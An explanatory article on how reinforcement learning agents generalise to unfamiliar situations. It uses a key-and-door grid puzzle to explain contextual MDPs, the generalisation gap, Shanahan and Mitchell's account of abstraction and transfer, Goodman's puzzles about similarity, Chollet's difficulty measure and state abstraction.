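# Why abstractions transfer: concepts that apply beyond the experience they were learned from, and what this means for reinforcement learning agents

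## Reinforcement learning agents and unfamiliar situations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have trained agents to play chess and Atari games and to grasp objects with a robot arm. These agents often do very well in the situations they trained on, then fail in others that look almost the same to a person. Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace these failures to concepts that do not apply widely enough beyond the experience they were learned from. It therefore matters what "unfamiliar" means for an agent and how researchers measure success in unfamiliar situations.

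### The learning loop

In one small grid puzzle, an agent starts in one room and the goal square is in the next. A locked red door separates the rooms, and a red key lies somewhere on the floor of the first. The agent has to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal. MiniGrid, a library of grid worlds common in this research, includes a version called DoorKey.

The agent learns in a loop. At each time step it receives a description of its situation and picks an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent's direct control, then returns a number (the reward) and a new situation. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the few actions MiniGrid allows: move forward, turn left or right, pick up an object, drop it, "toggle" an object (which is how doors open), and declare the task complete. An episode is one attempt at the puzzle,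 from the start until the agent reaches the goal or a time limit.

The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, writes it as five items, M = (S, A, R, T, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state of the puzzle records where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open.
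- A is the set of actions.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Toggling the red door with the red key in hand leads to a state with the door open. Toggling it empty-handed changes nothing.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Below 1, it makes later rewards count for less.

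The states must be Markov, meaning that each one includes everything about the past that still affects the future (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*). A description of the puzzle that left out whether the agent is carrying the key would not be Markov, because the same toggle action would sometimes open the door and sometimes not.

The agent's objective is the largest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come with the later ones scaled down:

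G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows why discounting matters. A robot earns 1 for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discount, and its escapes never improve because a slow escape earns as much as a fast one. In DoorKey, the reward itself is smaller when the agent takes longer. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent earns nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door, and 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max for reaching the goal after t steps, where t_max is the time limit. An agent that needs 20 steps out of 200 earns 0.91.

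In an MDP, the agent observes the whole state. In MiniGrid, it usually does not. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) describes a version in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 tiles in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) represents this by adding a set of possible observations and a function that maps each state to an observation. For example, a goal square behind a closed door is part of the state but does not appear in the observation. Because different states can look identical, a good choice of action often depends on memory, such as remembering a key that was in view three steps ago.

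### What a policy and a deep network contribute

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. In an MDP it is a function π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For a tiny puzzle the policy could be a table with one row per state, but tables soon grow too long. A single 8 × 8 floor plan with 64 positions for the agent, 4 directions, 64 positions for the key and a door that is open or shut has 32,768 states. Agents that work from images face far more possible inputs. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent sees each maze as a 128 × 128 colour image, which is 49,152 numbers per time step.

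Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in an observation and outputs action probabilities, and training changes the weights to favour choices that bring more return. The network processes the observation in several layers, and the choice of action depends only on the last layer's output. Konidaris argues that this pushes the network to turn raw input into a new description suited to choosing actions.

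A table has no row for a state the agent has never met, but a neural network still produces an action for it. For example, a network trained on pictures of red doors will produce an action when given its first picture of a blue door. Whether that action is any good depends on which features of the red-door pictures the network learned to rely on.

### Environments indexed by a context

Researchers long tested agents mostly in the same environments they had trained them in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this practice hid how often the resulting policies failed on slightly altered versions of the same task, even when only the random seed that set the starting position had changed. Much of the field still uses the survey's framework.

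Its central object is the contextual Markov decision process, a collection of MDPs in which a label, called the context, identifies each one. The context stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. It may affect the starting state, the transition rules, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of actions. In the door puzzle, a context could consist of the colour of the key and door, the map size, the wall layout and the type of lock. The agent may or may not observe the context directly.

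The experimenter then chooses sets of training and test contexts. The agent learns in the training contexts, and its score is its expected return in the test contexts. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels, the usual procedure is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce.

A test is in-distribution if its contexts come from the same probability distribution as the training contexts, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. The label therefore depends on both the training and the test. For example, a blue door is out-of-distribution for an agent that trained only on red doors, but in-distribution for one that trained on doors of every colour, chosen at random.

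### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

The mildest test uses new samples from the training distribution. For example, an agent trains on 200 maps with red doors and then gets a 201st from the same generator. The agent can still fail on the new map. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training maximises the average return over a limited number of environments, so a policy can fit those few too closely.

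Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) give a second reason in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, its map reading may succeed less than 95 percent of the time, which would make peeking the better habit, but the robot could not have learned this from its training returns.

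A harder test uses new combinations of familiar features. Suppose the training rooms contained red keys, red doors and some blue balls that served no purpose. The agent has seen blue objects and doors, but never a blue door. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and give an example from physics. During training, either friction or gravity varies while the other stays at its normal value. At test, both are low at once. The researchers expect this task to be much harder than if friction and gravity had varied together in training, because the agent has had no chance to learn that both can change at once.

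The blue door is a different and harder problem if the agent never saw blue in training, on a door or anything else. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of this type in its maze experiments, where green goals, circles and hollow diamonds appear only at evaluation.

A third test uses larger or longer versions of a task. For example, the agent trains on small maps and then has to find the key on a big one. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* reports this kind of experiment, with a 16 × 16 grid as the larger map. Sizes have an order, unlike colours, so an agent that has practised on several sizes has a better chance on a still larger one than an agent that has practised on only one.

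The last category is new kinds of task. For example, the goal is now under a lid that opens when the agent toggles a lever on the far side of the room, and there is no key or door. The framework can describe this task, because a context may change the transition rules and the toggle action already exists, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to succeed. Kirk and colleagues note that one could design collections of environments in which transfer to new contexts is impossible without strong prior knowledge of them.

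Their survey ranks the difficulty of generalising by how the test values relate to the training values. Values inside a familiar range are easiest, then unseen combinations, then values beyond the range of an ordered factor such as size, and finally new values of an unordered factor such as colour or type of object. For the harder cases, they see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly" with standard methods alone. They are referring to policies that begin with no earlier experience, and they suggest that prior knowledge from related environments, suitable assumptions built into the network, or adaptation during the test might help.

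Many benchmarks cannot test separately how an agent handles different kinds of change. If one random seed sets the colour, size and layout, the experimenter can control only how many seeds the agent trains on. A good score on Procgen therefore shows that a policy copes with new levels in general, but not which specific changes it can handle. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some of the variety at random but let the experimenter control the important factors.

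### Zero-shot transfer and adaptation

Transfer is better performance in one setting because of what the agent learned in another. It is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the new task. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), which adopts the survey's division into training and test contexts, states this condition as no gradient updates during evaluation, so the network's weights don't change.

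A policy with memory can still change its behaviour when its weights are fixed, because it can respond to the results of its own actions. If the room with the blue door contains a red key and a blue key, an agent that tries the red key, finds the door still shut and goes back for the blue one has adapted within the episode. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot. They exclude learning that carries over from one test episode to the next, such as making a thousand attempts at the blue door and updating the weights after each.

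An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how much adapting within an episode can matter. They turned image labelling into a small reinforcement learning task in which the agent guesses a picture's label until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so on new pictures it was either right at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. A variant that moved to its next most likely label after each mistake performed equally well in training and better at test.

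Ghosh and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, limited training leaves an agent uncertain about how to use an observation even when it contains all the information the task requires, so the new situation is in effect partly hidden. Similarly, in the door puzzle, an agent trained only on red doors can't tell whether to "fetch the red key" or "fetch the key that matches the door", because both rules work for every door in its training set, though only the second works for a blue door.

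Zero-shot performance matters in practice even for agents that will go on learning, because an agent that starts badly may do damage before it improves, and any safety check on a policy may need repeating after each update. *Before We Adapt* (2026) studies this initial performance, using controlled changes in physical conditions and in the form of the observations to find which changes limit the reuse of what an agent has already learned.

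### The generalisation gap

A common measure of how well a policy carries over is the generalisation gap, its return on the training contexts minus its return on the test contexts:

gap(π) = return(π, training) − return(π, test)

Here are invented figures for three agents that trained on red doors and then took a test with blue ones.

| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
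| Fully trained | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Stopped early in training | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Acts at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The random agent has a gap of zero but almost never reaches the goal. The fully trained agent has by far the largest gap but is still the best of the three at opening blue doors. A small gap means only that the training and test scores are close, which can happen because both are low. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents first by test return and using the gap as a supplement. They add that when the real setting will differ from any benchmark, someone might prefer the agent whose performance drops less because it is more predictable.

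The gap can also be misleading in the other direction. With the same DoorKey reward and 200-step limit, a flawless agent's return falls from 0.91 on a small map, where the shortest route takes 20 steps, to 0.73 on a large map, where it takes 60. The gap of 0.18 comes entirely from the longer route, since the agent makes no mistakes on either map.

In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by training a second agent directly in the test environment and subtracting the first agent's test return from the second's. This difference, the estimated generalisation regret, measures how much return the first agent lost by training elsewhere. It would be zero for the flawless agent on the large map.

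Hüyük and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the door puzzle. They trained agents in small mazes where the key and door were both red, both green or both blue, with each colour tied to one position of the door. They then tested the agents in mazes where both were always grey. Colour did not affect how the mazes worked. On a scale where the worst possible regret is 1, an ordinary agent's regret was 0.002 in training and its generalisation regret was 0.911 in the grey mazes. Both figures were zero when they recoloured every key and door grey before the picture reached the network.

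## Shanahan and Mitchell's argument that abstraction makes transfer possible

Hüyük and colleagues' agents failed in the grey mazes because they had learned to rely on colour. Shanahan and Mitchell trace such failures to concepts that are too narrow, and argue that transfer depends on concepts that fit both the old setting and the new one.

### The argument in steps

Shanahan and Mitchell use "abstraction" as a collective name for seeing similarities, forming concepts and applying them. Their argument runs as follows:

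1. An agent chooses well by working out how its present situation resembles situations it has met before. It need not do this consciously, as long as whatever produces its actions does the job.
2. To see a similarity between two things is to notice that they are alike in some respects and to conclude that they are alike in others.
3. An agent that sees similarities among many things can form a concept that covers them all. It can then recognise a new thing as another instance and infer something about it that it has not observed.
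4. Things that look different on the surface can be alike at a deeper level, and an agent can use these deeper similarities for transfer.
5. To do so, it needs concepts that are useful in contexts other than the ones they came from. A concept's domain of application (the situations where an agent can usefully apply it) must therefore be larger than its domain of acquisition (the situations the agent learned it from).
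6. The larger and more diverse the domain of application is, compared with the domain of acquisition, the wider the transfer gap the agent can cross. The transfer gap is how far the situation an agent must handle lies from the experience it learned from.

If an agent trained on 200 maps with red doors learns the concept "red keys open red doors", it can handle a new map with a red door but not one with a blue door. "A key opens the door of its own colour" works for doors of every colour. "When something blocks the way, look for whatever removes it" also covers a lid that opens with a lever, though it gives the agent much less guidance. All three concepts fit the same 200 maps, so they have the same domain of acquisition, but their domains of application are very different.

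Much of the argument consists of definitions, but the claim that things that differ on the surface can be alike at a deeper level is about the world, and it could have been false. If every change of colour came with new laws of physics, practice with red doors would not help with blue ones, no matter how clever the agent.

### Josie's journeys

Shanahan and Mitchell illustrate the argument with an invented five-year-old called Josie. On most weekdays, she and her mother leave the house, drive a short way to nursery and go in through the entrance. At weekends, she and her father often walk up the hill and round a corner to the shops, where they enter the supermarket through sliding doors. From outings like these, Josie has formed the concept of a journey.

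Josie then plays a new computer game in which she has to fetch a magic ring from a faraway castle. She knows to look for a means of transport, and there is a unicorn that might carry her.

| Part of a journey | To nursery | To the shops | In the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Home | Home | Wherever her character starts |
| Movement | By car | On foot | Perhaps by unicorn |
| Obstacles | The entrance | The corner, the sliding doors | Not yet known |
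| Destination | Nursery | Supermarket | Castle |

Almost nothing in the last column looks like anything in the other two, but the types of event and their order carry over. Details such as the colour of the car and the other people in the street are not part of the concept.

Josie's conclusion is only a guess, since the unicorn may turn out to be scenery. But looking for transport is a sensible first step, and it gives her an advantage over someone who presses buttons at random. Besides having the concept of a journey, she has to notice that fetching the ring involves travelling and that a unicorn can serve the same purpose as a car. The example is a thought experiment, so it makes the argument easier to follow but is not evidence that children reason this way.

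According to Shanahan and Mitchell, the concepts with the widest application belong to "foundational common sense". They include object, path, obstacle, portal and container in everyday physics, and meeting, giving, taking and helping in social life. People acquire these concepts through basic physical interaction with the world, as other animals do to a lesser degree. A toddler may learn about containers from a few cups and boxes, but the concept is also useful in kitchens, warehouses and laboratories. An agent with the concepts of obstacle and portal would at least have a reason to look for a way to open a container's lid.

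Shanahan and Mitchell add that the same concepts structure more abstract thought, as when people speak of life as a journey or of obstacles in a career. These are weaker examples of transfer because they count only if experience with real obstacles makes someone better at handling a career, and a figure of speech does not establish that.

### Is the requirement true by definition?

Suppose a concept helps an agent in a new situation. The situation is outside the domain of acquisition because it is new, and inside the domain of application because that domain consists of the situations where the concept is useful. If the concept is still useful where the agent learned it, the domain of application must be larger than the domain of acquisition. This argument doesn't depend on how agents learn or think, so it would hold even for a concept that an agent picked at random and that happened to help.

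The requirement is therefore close to a restatement when read as a condition on transfer through concepts, and Shanahan and Mitchell introduce it with the phrase "in other words".

An agent can apply any concept anywhere. For example, it could treat a red ball as a red key and push it against a door. If the requirement didn't include the word "usefully", this failed attempt would enlarge the concept's domain of application, and the requirement would be far too easy to meet. The word limits the domain to successful applications, but then nobody knows how large the domain is until the agent has succeeded or failed.

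An experimenter can avoid this problem by describing a concept's domain of application before looking at the results, specifying which features the agent relies on, which it ignores and what it infers. An agent that learned "fetch the red key" should then fail at a blue door, while one that learned "fetch the key that matches the door" should succeed there but fail at the lid with the lever. These predictions can be checked. Hüyük and colleagues' grey mazes tested a prediction of this kind, that an agent relying on colour should fail there.

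Shanahan and Mitchell also claim that concepts are the key to transfer, but this is hard to test. They use templates (concepts with open slots for actors, objects and events) to characterise flexible behaviour, and they do not require a machine to hold explicit structures of this kind in its memory. Almost any agent that behaved flexibly enough would therefore count as having the concept. To test the claim, a researcher would have to find out what the agent relies on, as well as how well it performs.

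### What breadth explains

Shanahan and Mitchell attribute the usefulness of the concept of a journey in new circumstances to the fact that it captures narrative structure and leaves out detail. Those two features, together with the game's similar structure, explain both why the concept is broad and why it helps Josie find the castle. The concept's breadth does not itself explain why it transfers. Similarly, a broad-spectrum antibiotic cures a particular infection because it attacks something many kinds of bacteria have in common. This also explains why it cures many other infections, but the number of infections it cures does not explain why it cures any one of them.

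Neither feature is enough alone. A complete memory of one drive to nursery has plenty of structure, but so much detail that it fits only other drives to nursery. The concept "thing" leaves out all the detail, so it fits the castle, the unicorn and the ring equally well and doesn't help Josie decide what to do.

A broad concept also may not cover a particular gap. One concept might work in a million mazes, and another in only a hundred situations, one of which is the lid with the lever. The narrower concept is better for that puzzle. Breadth matters more when nobody knows what the agent will face next, because a concept with more varied uses is more likely to apply.

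A concept can transfer only to situations within its domain of application, but being within that domain doesn't guarantee transfer. An agent that knows keys open doors might not recognise a card reader as a lock. It might recognise the lock but mistake another object for the key, or find the right key but be unable to reach it.

A wide concept is not necessary for success in a new situation either. An agent that tries every key in turn will open the blue door without any idea of matching colours. The blue door is not new to an agent that has trained on every colour of door, because its designers widened its experience instead of its concepts.

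### Identical elements

Psychologists were arguing about what carries over from one task to another long before artificial agents existed. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported experiments in which people practised estimating the areas of paper shapes, learning the true area after each guess. They became much better at judging the rectangles they had trained on but improved less on other shapes, and all but one of them improved more on new areas when the shape was familiar. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where the two tasks share identical elements, and that it could even do harm elsewhere.

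On a narrow reading, this rules out Josie's success, because no element of the nursery run, such as the car or the entrance, appears in the game. But Thorndike and Woodworth also counted ideas and habits as elements. Their example of an idea was remembering that a certain rectangle measures 49 square centimetres and judging a triangle against it. Their example of a habit was adding a little to each estimate after finding that one tends to guess low. If ideas and habits count, the order of events in a journey could count too, and their view comes close to Shanahan and Mitchell's.

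It is then open to the same charge of triviality, because after any successful transfer someone can find a shared element and credit the transfer to it. The remedy is again to name the element before running the test.

The two views still differ on how far transfer extends. Thorndike and Woodworth found that the benefit of practice fell quickly as the material changed, and they inferred that it runs out sooner than people had supposed. Shanahan and Mitchell think that some concepts apply in situations very different from those in which they were learned. The 1901 experiments are not strong evidence against this, since judging areas is a narrow perceptual skill, but they are a good reason not to assume that practice at one task improves a general ability.

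### Which similarities count

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity explained much less than people expected. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", he points out that any two things have some property in common, so calling them similar is uninformative. Counting shared properties does not help. Suppose the world consists of a key, a door and a ball, and every possible grouping of them counts as a property. The key and the door then share exactly two properties: belonging to the group of those two, and belonging to the group of all three. The other two pairs also share exactly two properties each. In a world of n things, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so no pair is more alike than any other.

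Stating how two things are alike is more informative than just calling them similar, but Goodman argues that it also makes the word "similar" superfluous. Saying that two keys are similar in being red means only that both are red. For Shanahan and Mitchell, this means that "deeper similarity" is a placeholder, and the explanation is incomplete until someone says what the two situations share, such as a movable object blocking the way.

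Goodman's best-known puzzle is about prediction. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to opposite predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. An agent in the door puzzle has the same problem. Its training fits the rule "fetch the key that matches the door" and the rule "fetch the key that matches the door until training ends, and the other key from then on" equally well.

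The second rule cannot be excluded just because it mentions a time, even though this makes it seem artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains why. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue": blue if examined before the date, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need to mention the date to define "green". Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in the same way, so no rule about the form or meaning of words picks out the right one. Some good hypotheses also mention a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of cosmological hypotheses that refer to events within 30 milliseconds of the Big Bang.

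Goodman's own answer was entrenchment, the idea that people prefer "green" because they have used it in many more past predictions. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this does not solve the problem. Entrenchment also doesn't help a network that starts with random weights, because the network has no past predictions to go by.

A more promising reply is that an agent's goals and the world's regularities select the respects that count. Goodman accepted that similarity is definite enough once the context is fixed. In his example of luggage at an airport, the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership, so they would sort the same bags differently. The psychologist Amos Tversky later showed how to build this into an exact measure. If A and B are the sets of features of two things, their similarity is

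s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A)

The first term counts the features they share, and the other two count the features that only one of them has. The function f gives more weight to features that matter in the context, and θ, α and β set the importance of each term.

For example, we can describe a red key as key-shaped, portable and red, a blue key as key-shaped, portable and blue, and a red ball as round, portable and red. If θ, α, β and all the feature weights are 1, the red key is equally similar to the blue key and the ball, with a score of 0 for each. But an agent whose task is to open doors has a reason to give shape more weight. If shape features have a weight of 3, the red key scores 2 with the blue key and −4 with the ball.

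This reply answers the objection that similarity is empty, but only part of the puzzle about prediction. In training, the sensible rule and its grue-like rival earn the same reward, so reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The sensible rule fits the world's regularities better, but the difference appears only after training ends. Those regularities explain why a good concept works, but not how an agent could have chosen it in advance. For that, the agent needs more varied experience or a built-in preference for some rules over others, called an inductive bias. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (2024) traces the importance of inductive bias to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning algorithm can perform well on all possible tasks.

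### How large is a domain?

Even if everyone agrees on the relevant respects, comparing two domains requires a way to measure them. Counting individual situations is too lenient, because an agent that trains on 200 maps and manages a 201st has already gone beyond the situations it learned from. Any learner that copes with new samples would meet the requirement. Shanahan and Mitchell agree that such a learner has generalised from its training set to the whole distribution. They evidently mean something more demanding by transfer, but they give no unit for measuring it.

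Interpolation and extrapolation can be defined geometrically. Each training example is treated as a point in space, whose coordinates might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For pins on a flat board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls it interpolation when a new point falls inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation when it falls outside.

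By this definition, nearly all machine learning on images is extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N random points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of those points unless N exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. This happens because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface. The outer 5 percent of the radius accounts for about 10 percent of a flat disc but 99.4 percent of a 100-dimensional ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

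Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They examined the internal representations of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they looked at 10 of the 512 dimensions, about 90 percent of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, only about 1 percent did. Since image classifiers perform very well anyway, the researchers conclude that being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model will do badly.

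Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the facts about high dimensions but measures in a different space. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then compressed the activity of their last hidden layer from 128 units to eight numbers, or sometimes four, while preserving their accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images were inside the hull. But closeness to training examples was a better guide to performance than the hull. Networks were more likely to classify images correctly if they were close to training examples, especially in better networks.

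The size of a transfer gap therefore depends on how one describes the situations. A blue door is far from anything the agent saw in training when described in pixels, but it is identical to the red doors when the description records only whether the key matches the door. An agent with the right abstraction has no gap in its own representation. A researcher who wants to compare the gaps that different agents cross needs a fixed description that does not depend on any of the agents.

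### Chollet's scale of difficulty

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, offers a different kind of scale, with three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known distribution, as when a classifier labels new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling situations the designers did not foresee within a wide category, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Josie's game is close to this last kind.

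To put a number on difficulty, Chollet compares computer programs. Let H(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y to work from. Call the shortest program that performs well enough in the test Sol, and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training TrainSol. The generalisation difficulty is

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

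The formula gives the fraction of the solution that the training solution leaves unexplained, although Chollet describes it as the fraction explained. This fraction is 0 if the training solution already works in the test, and close to 1 if the training solution is almost no help.

As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for doors of every colour is 100 bits long, and producing it from the shortest program for red doors takes 15 bits of changes. The difficulty is 15/100, or 0.15. If the shortest program for the lid with the lever is also 100 bits long, and starting from the red-door program saves only 20 of them, the difficulty is 0.80. Chollet defines a version of this measure for moving from one task to another, which is close to what Shanahan and Mitchell mean by a transfer gap.

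A second version also lets the program use the system's initial state, so prior knowledge reduces the difficulty. The gap to the castle game might be wide for a network with random weights but narrow for Josie, who already knows about journeys.

Chollet's measure also shows a danger in ignoring details. He imagines a program that labels points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled false and 0.15 is labeled true. The shortest rule is "true if above zero", which gives the wrong answer for the test point −0.1, whose correct label is true. A longer program that remembers both training points and copies the label of the nearer one labels it correctly. The short rule left out information that was needed for the test but not for training. An agent that keeps only what earned reward in training can make the same mistake.

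The scale is more useful for thinking than for measuring, because no program can calculate H for every input and the result depends on how much skill counts as good enough. Later researchers have looked for a measure that is easier to estimate. Boopathy and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measure how much information an inductive bias must supply beyond the training data. If only one in 1,024 of the rules that fit the training data also works in the test, picking a good one takes 10 bits. This connects the transfer gap to Goodman's puzzle, because the gap is wide when many rules fit the agent's experience but few of them still work afterwards.

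### The verdict of 2022 and the conditions left open

Shanahan and Mitchell applied their argument to the deep reinforcement learning agents of 2022. They thought these agents needed a great deal of training data and failed in unfamiliar situations because they could not form sufficiently general abstractions. Many papers had reported transfer, including to new combinations of features, but Shanahan and Mitchell judged it "severely limited" in every case. They saw no obstacle in principle to building agents that could do better.

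This verdict is now out of date, since by late 2026 the strongest language-model agents solve interactive games they have not seen before. Even in 2022, it did not follow from the argument alone. Shanahan and Mitchell's main example was a set of tasks on which children outperformed artificial agents, and they acknowledged that the agents had experience only of a very simple virtual world, while the children had years of real experience. The agents' failure could mean that they were unable to form general concepts, or that they had too little experience to form them from.

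The argument also leaves open what has to be true of a concept, an agent and a new situation for transfer to succeed. In the case of the blue door, there are at least these conditions:

- The agent's concept leaves out the colour red but keeps the match between key and door.
- Its experience was varied enough to favour "the matching key" over "the red key", or it had a built-in preference for the better rule.
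- It recognises the blue door as a case where the concept applies.
- It works out which object in the room is the matching key.
- Matching keys really do open blue doors.
- It can reach the key, pick it up and carry it to the door.

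## What an abstraction must ignore and what it must keep

To open doors of every colour, an agent must ignore which colour the key is but keep track of whether it matches the door. Reinforcement learning researchers study such choices with state abstractions, functions that determine which situations an agent treats as the same.

### Merging states

A state abstraction φ (phi) maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the agent cannot distinguish the two states, so it chooses actions by the same rule in both. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives the example of a door-opening skill, which must ignore the colour of the door and the shape of the key if the agent is to transfer it from one task to another.

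An 8 × 8 version of the door puzzle has 32,768 states if the key and door are always red, and 196,608 if they can share any one of six colours. An abstraction that ignores the shared colour brings the number back to 32,768, and whatever the agent learns about red doors then applies immediately to the other five colours. But if the room also contains a key of the wrong colour, the abstraction must record which key matches the door, or the agent can only guess which one to use.

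One abstraction is finer than another if it separates every pair of states that the other separates. The finest abstraction separates all states, so nothing the agent learns in one state carries over to another. The coarsest groups all states into one, so the agent behaves the same way everywhere.

Merging states can also make the world look unpredictable. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, action a leads from state 1 to state 2a, and action b leads to 2b. If the agent then takes action a, it goes from 2a to state 3 with no reward, or from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. Once 2a and 2b are merged, the abstract states are no longer Markov, because the result of action a depends on what the agent did one step earlier, which the abstract state does not record.

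Averaging over the merged states still produces an abstract MDP. With equal weights for 2a and 2b, action a leads to state 3 with 50 percent probability in the abstract model, although the original task is deterministic. The weights that best describe the agent's experience depend on how often it visits each state, which may change between training and test.

### Which mergers are safe

Suppose an agent is in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a room with a prize worth 1, and the walls of this room are red in some episodes and blue in others. The right door leads to a room with a prize worth 0.2. In either room, the agent gets the prize by walking forward. It can also stay in the hallway and collect 0.7. There is no discounting.

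Merging the red and blue versions of the left room is safe because every action has the same result in both. Merging the left room with the right room is unsafe because, although walking forward is the best action in each, the agent loses the information it needs to choose between them. With equal weights, the merged room is worth 0.6, the average of 1 and 0.2, so an agent that plans with this model stays in the hallway for 0.7 and misses the prize of 1.

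In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) defined five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves. Several of them use action values. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates these values by trial and error. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises the results for planning and Q-learning.

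| What merged states must share | Planning with the abstract model | Q-learning on abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal choices, but the estimates may never settle |
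| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

The conditions become weaker down the table, so the lower ones allow more merging. The red and blue versions of the left room satisfy all five conditions, while the left and right rooms satisfy only the last.

The first kind is also known as bisimulation, and the smaller MDP it produces is a model reduction. Two states s₁ and s₂ can belong to the same block (a group of merged states) if, for every action a and every block B,

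R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summing over all s′ in B.

The second line requires the same probability of moving into each block, but not into each individual state. Two red-door states can therefore be equivalent to two blue-door states even though no action leads from one pair to the other. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gave an algorithm that starts from any grouping of the states and splits its blocks only as far as the transition condition requires.

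An abstraction that preserves more than the agent needs can leave many unnecessary states. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose states record the agent's column, row, colour and the value of a counter. Raising the counter always carries a penalty of 1, while changing colour carries a penalty of 1 plus the current colour's number. An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values has to keep the colour, because it affects the value of changing colour. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both colour and counter. If colour and counter can each take 100 values, every grid position has 10,000 states before abstraction, 100 under the first abstraction and one under the second. An abstraction that preserves only the best action drops the row as well, and planning with the column alone then gives a suboptimal policy.

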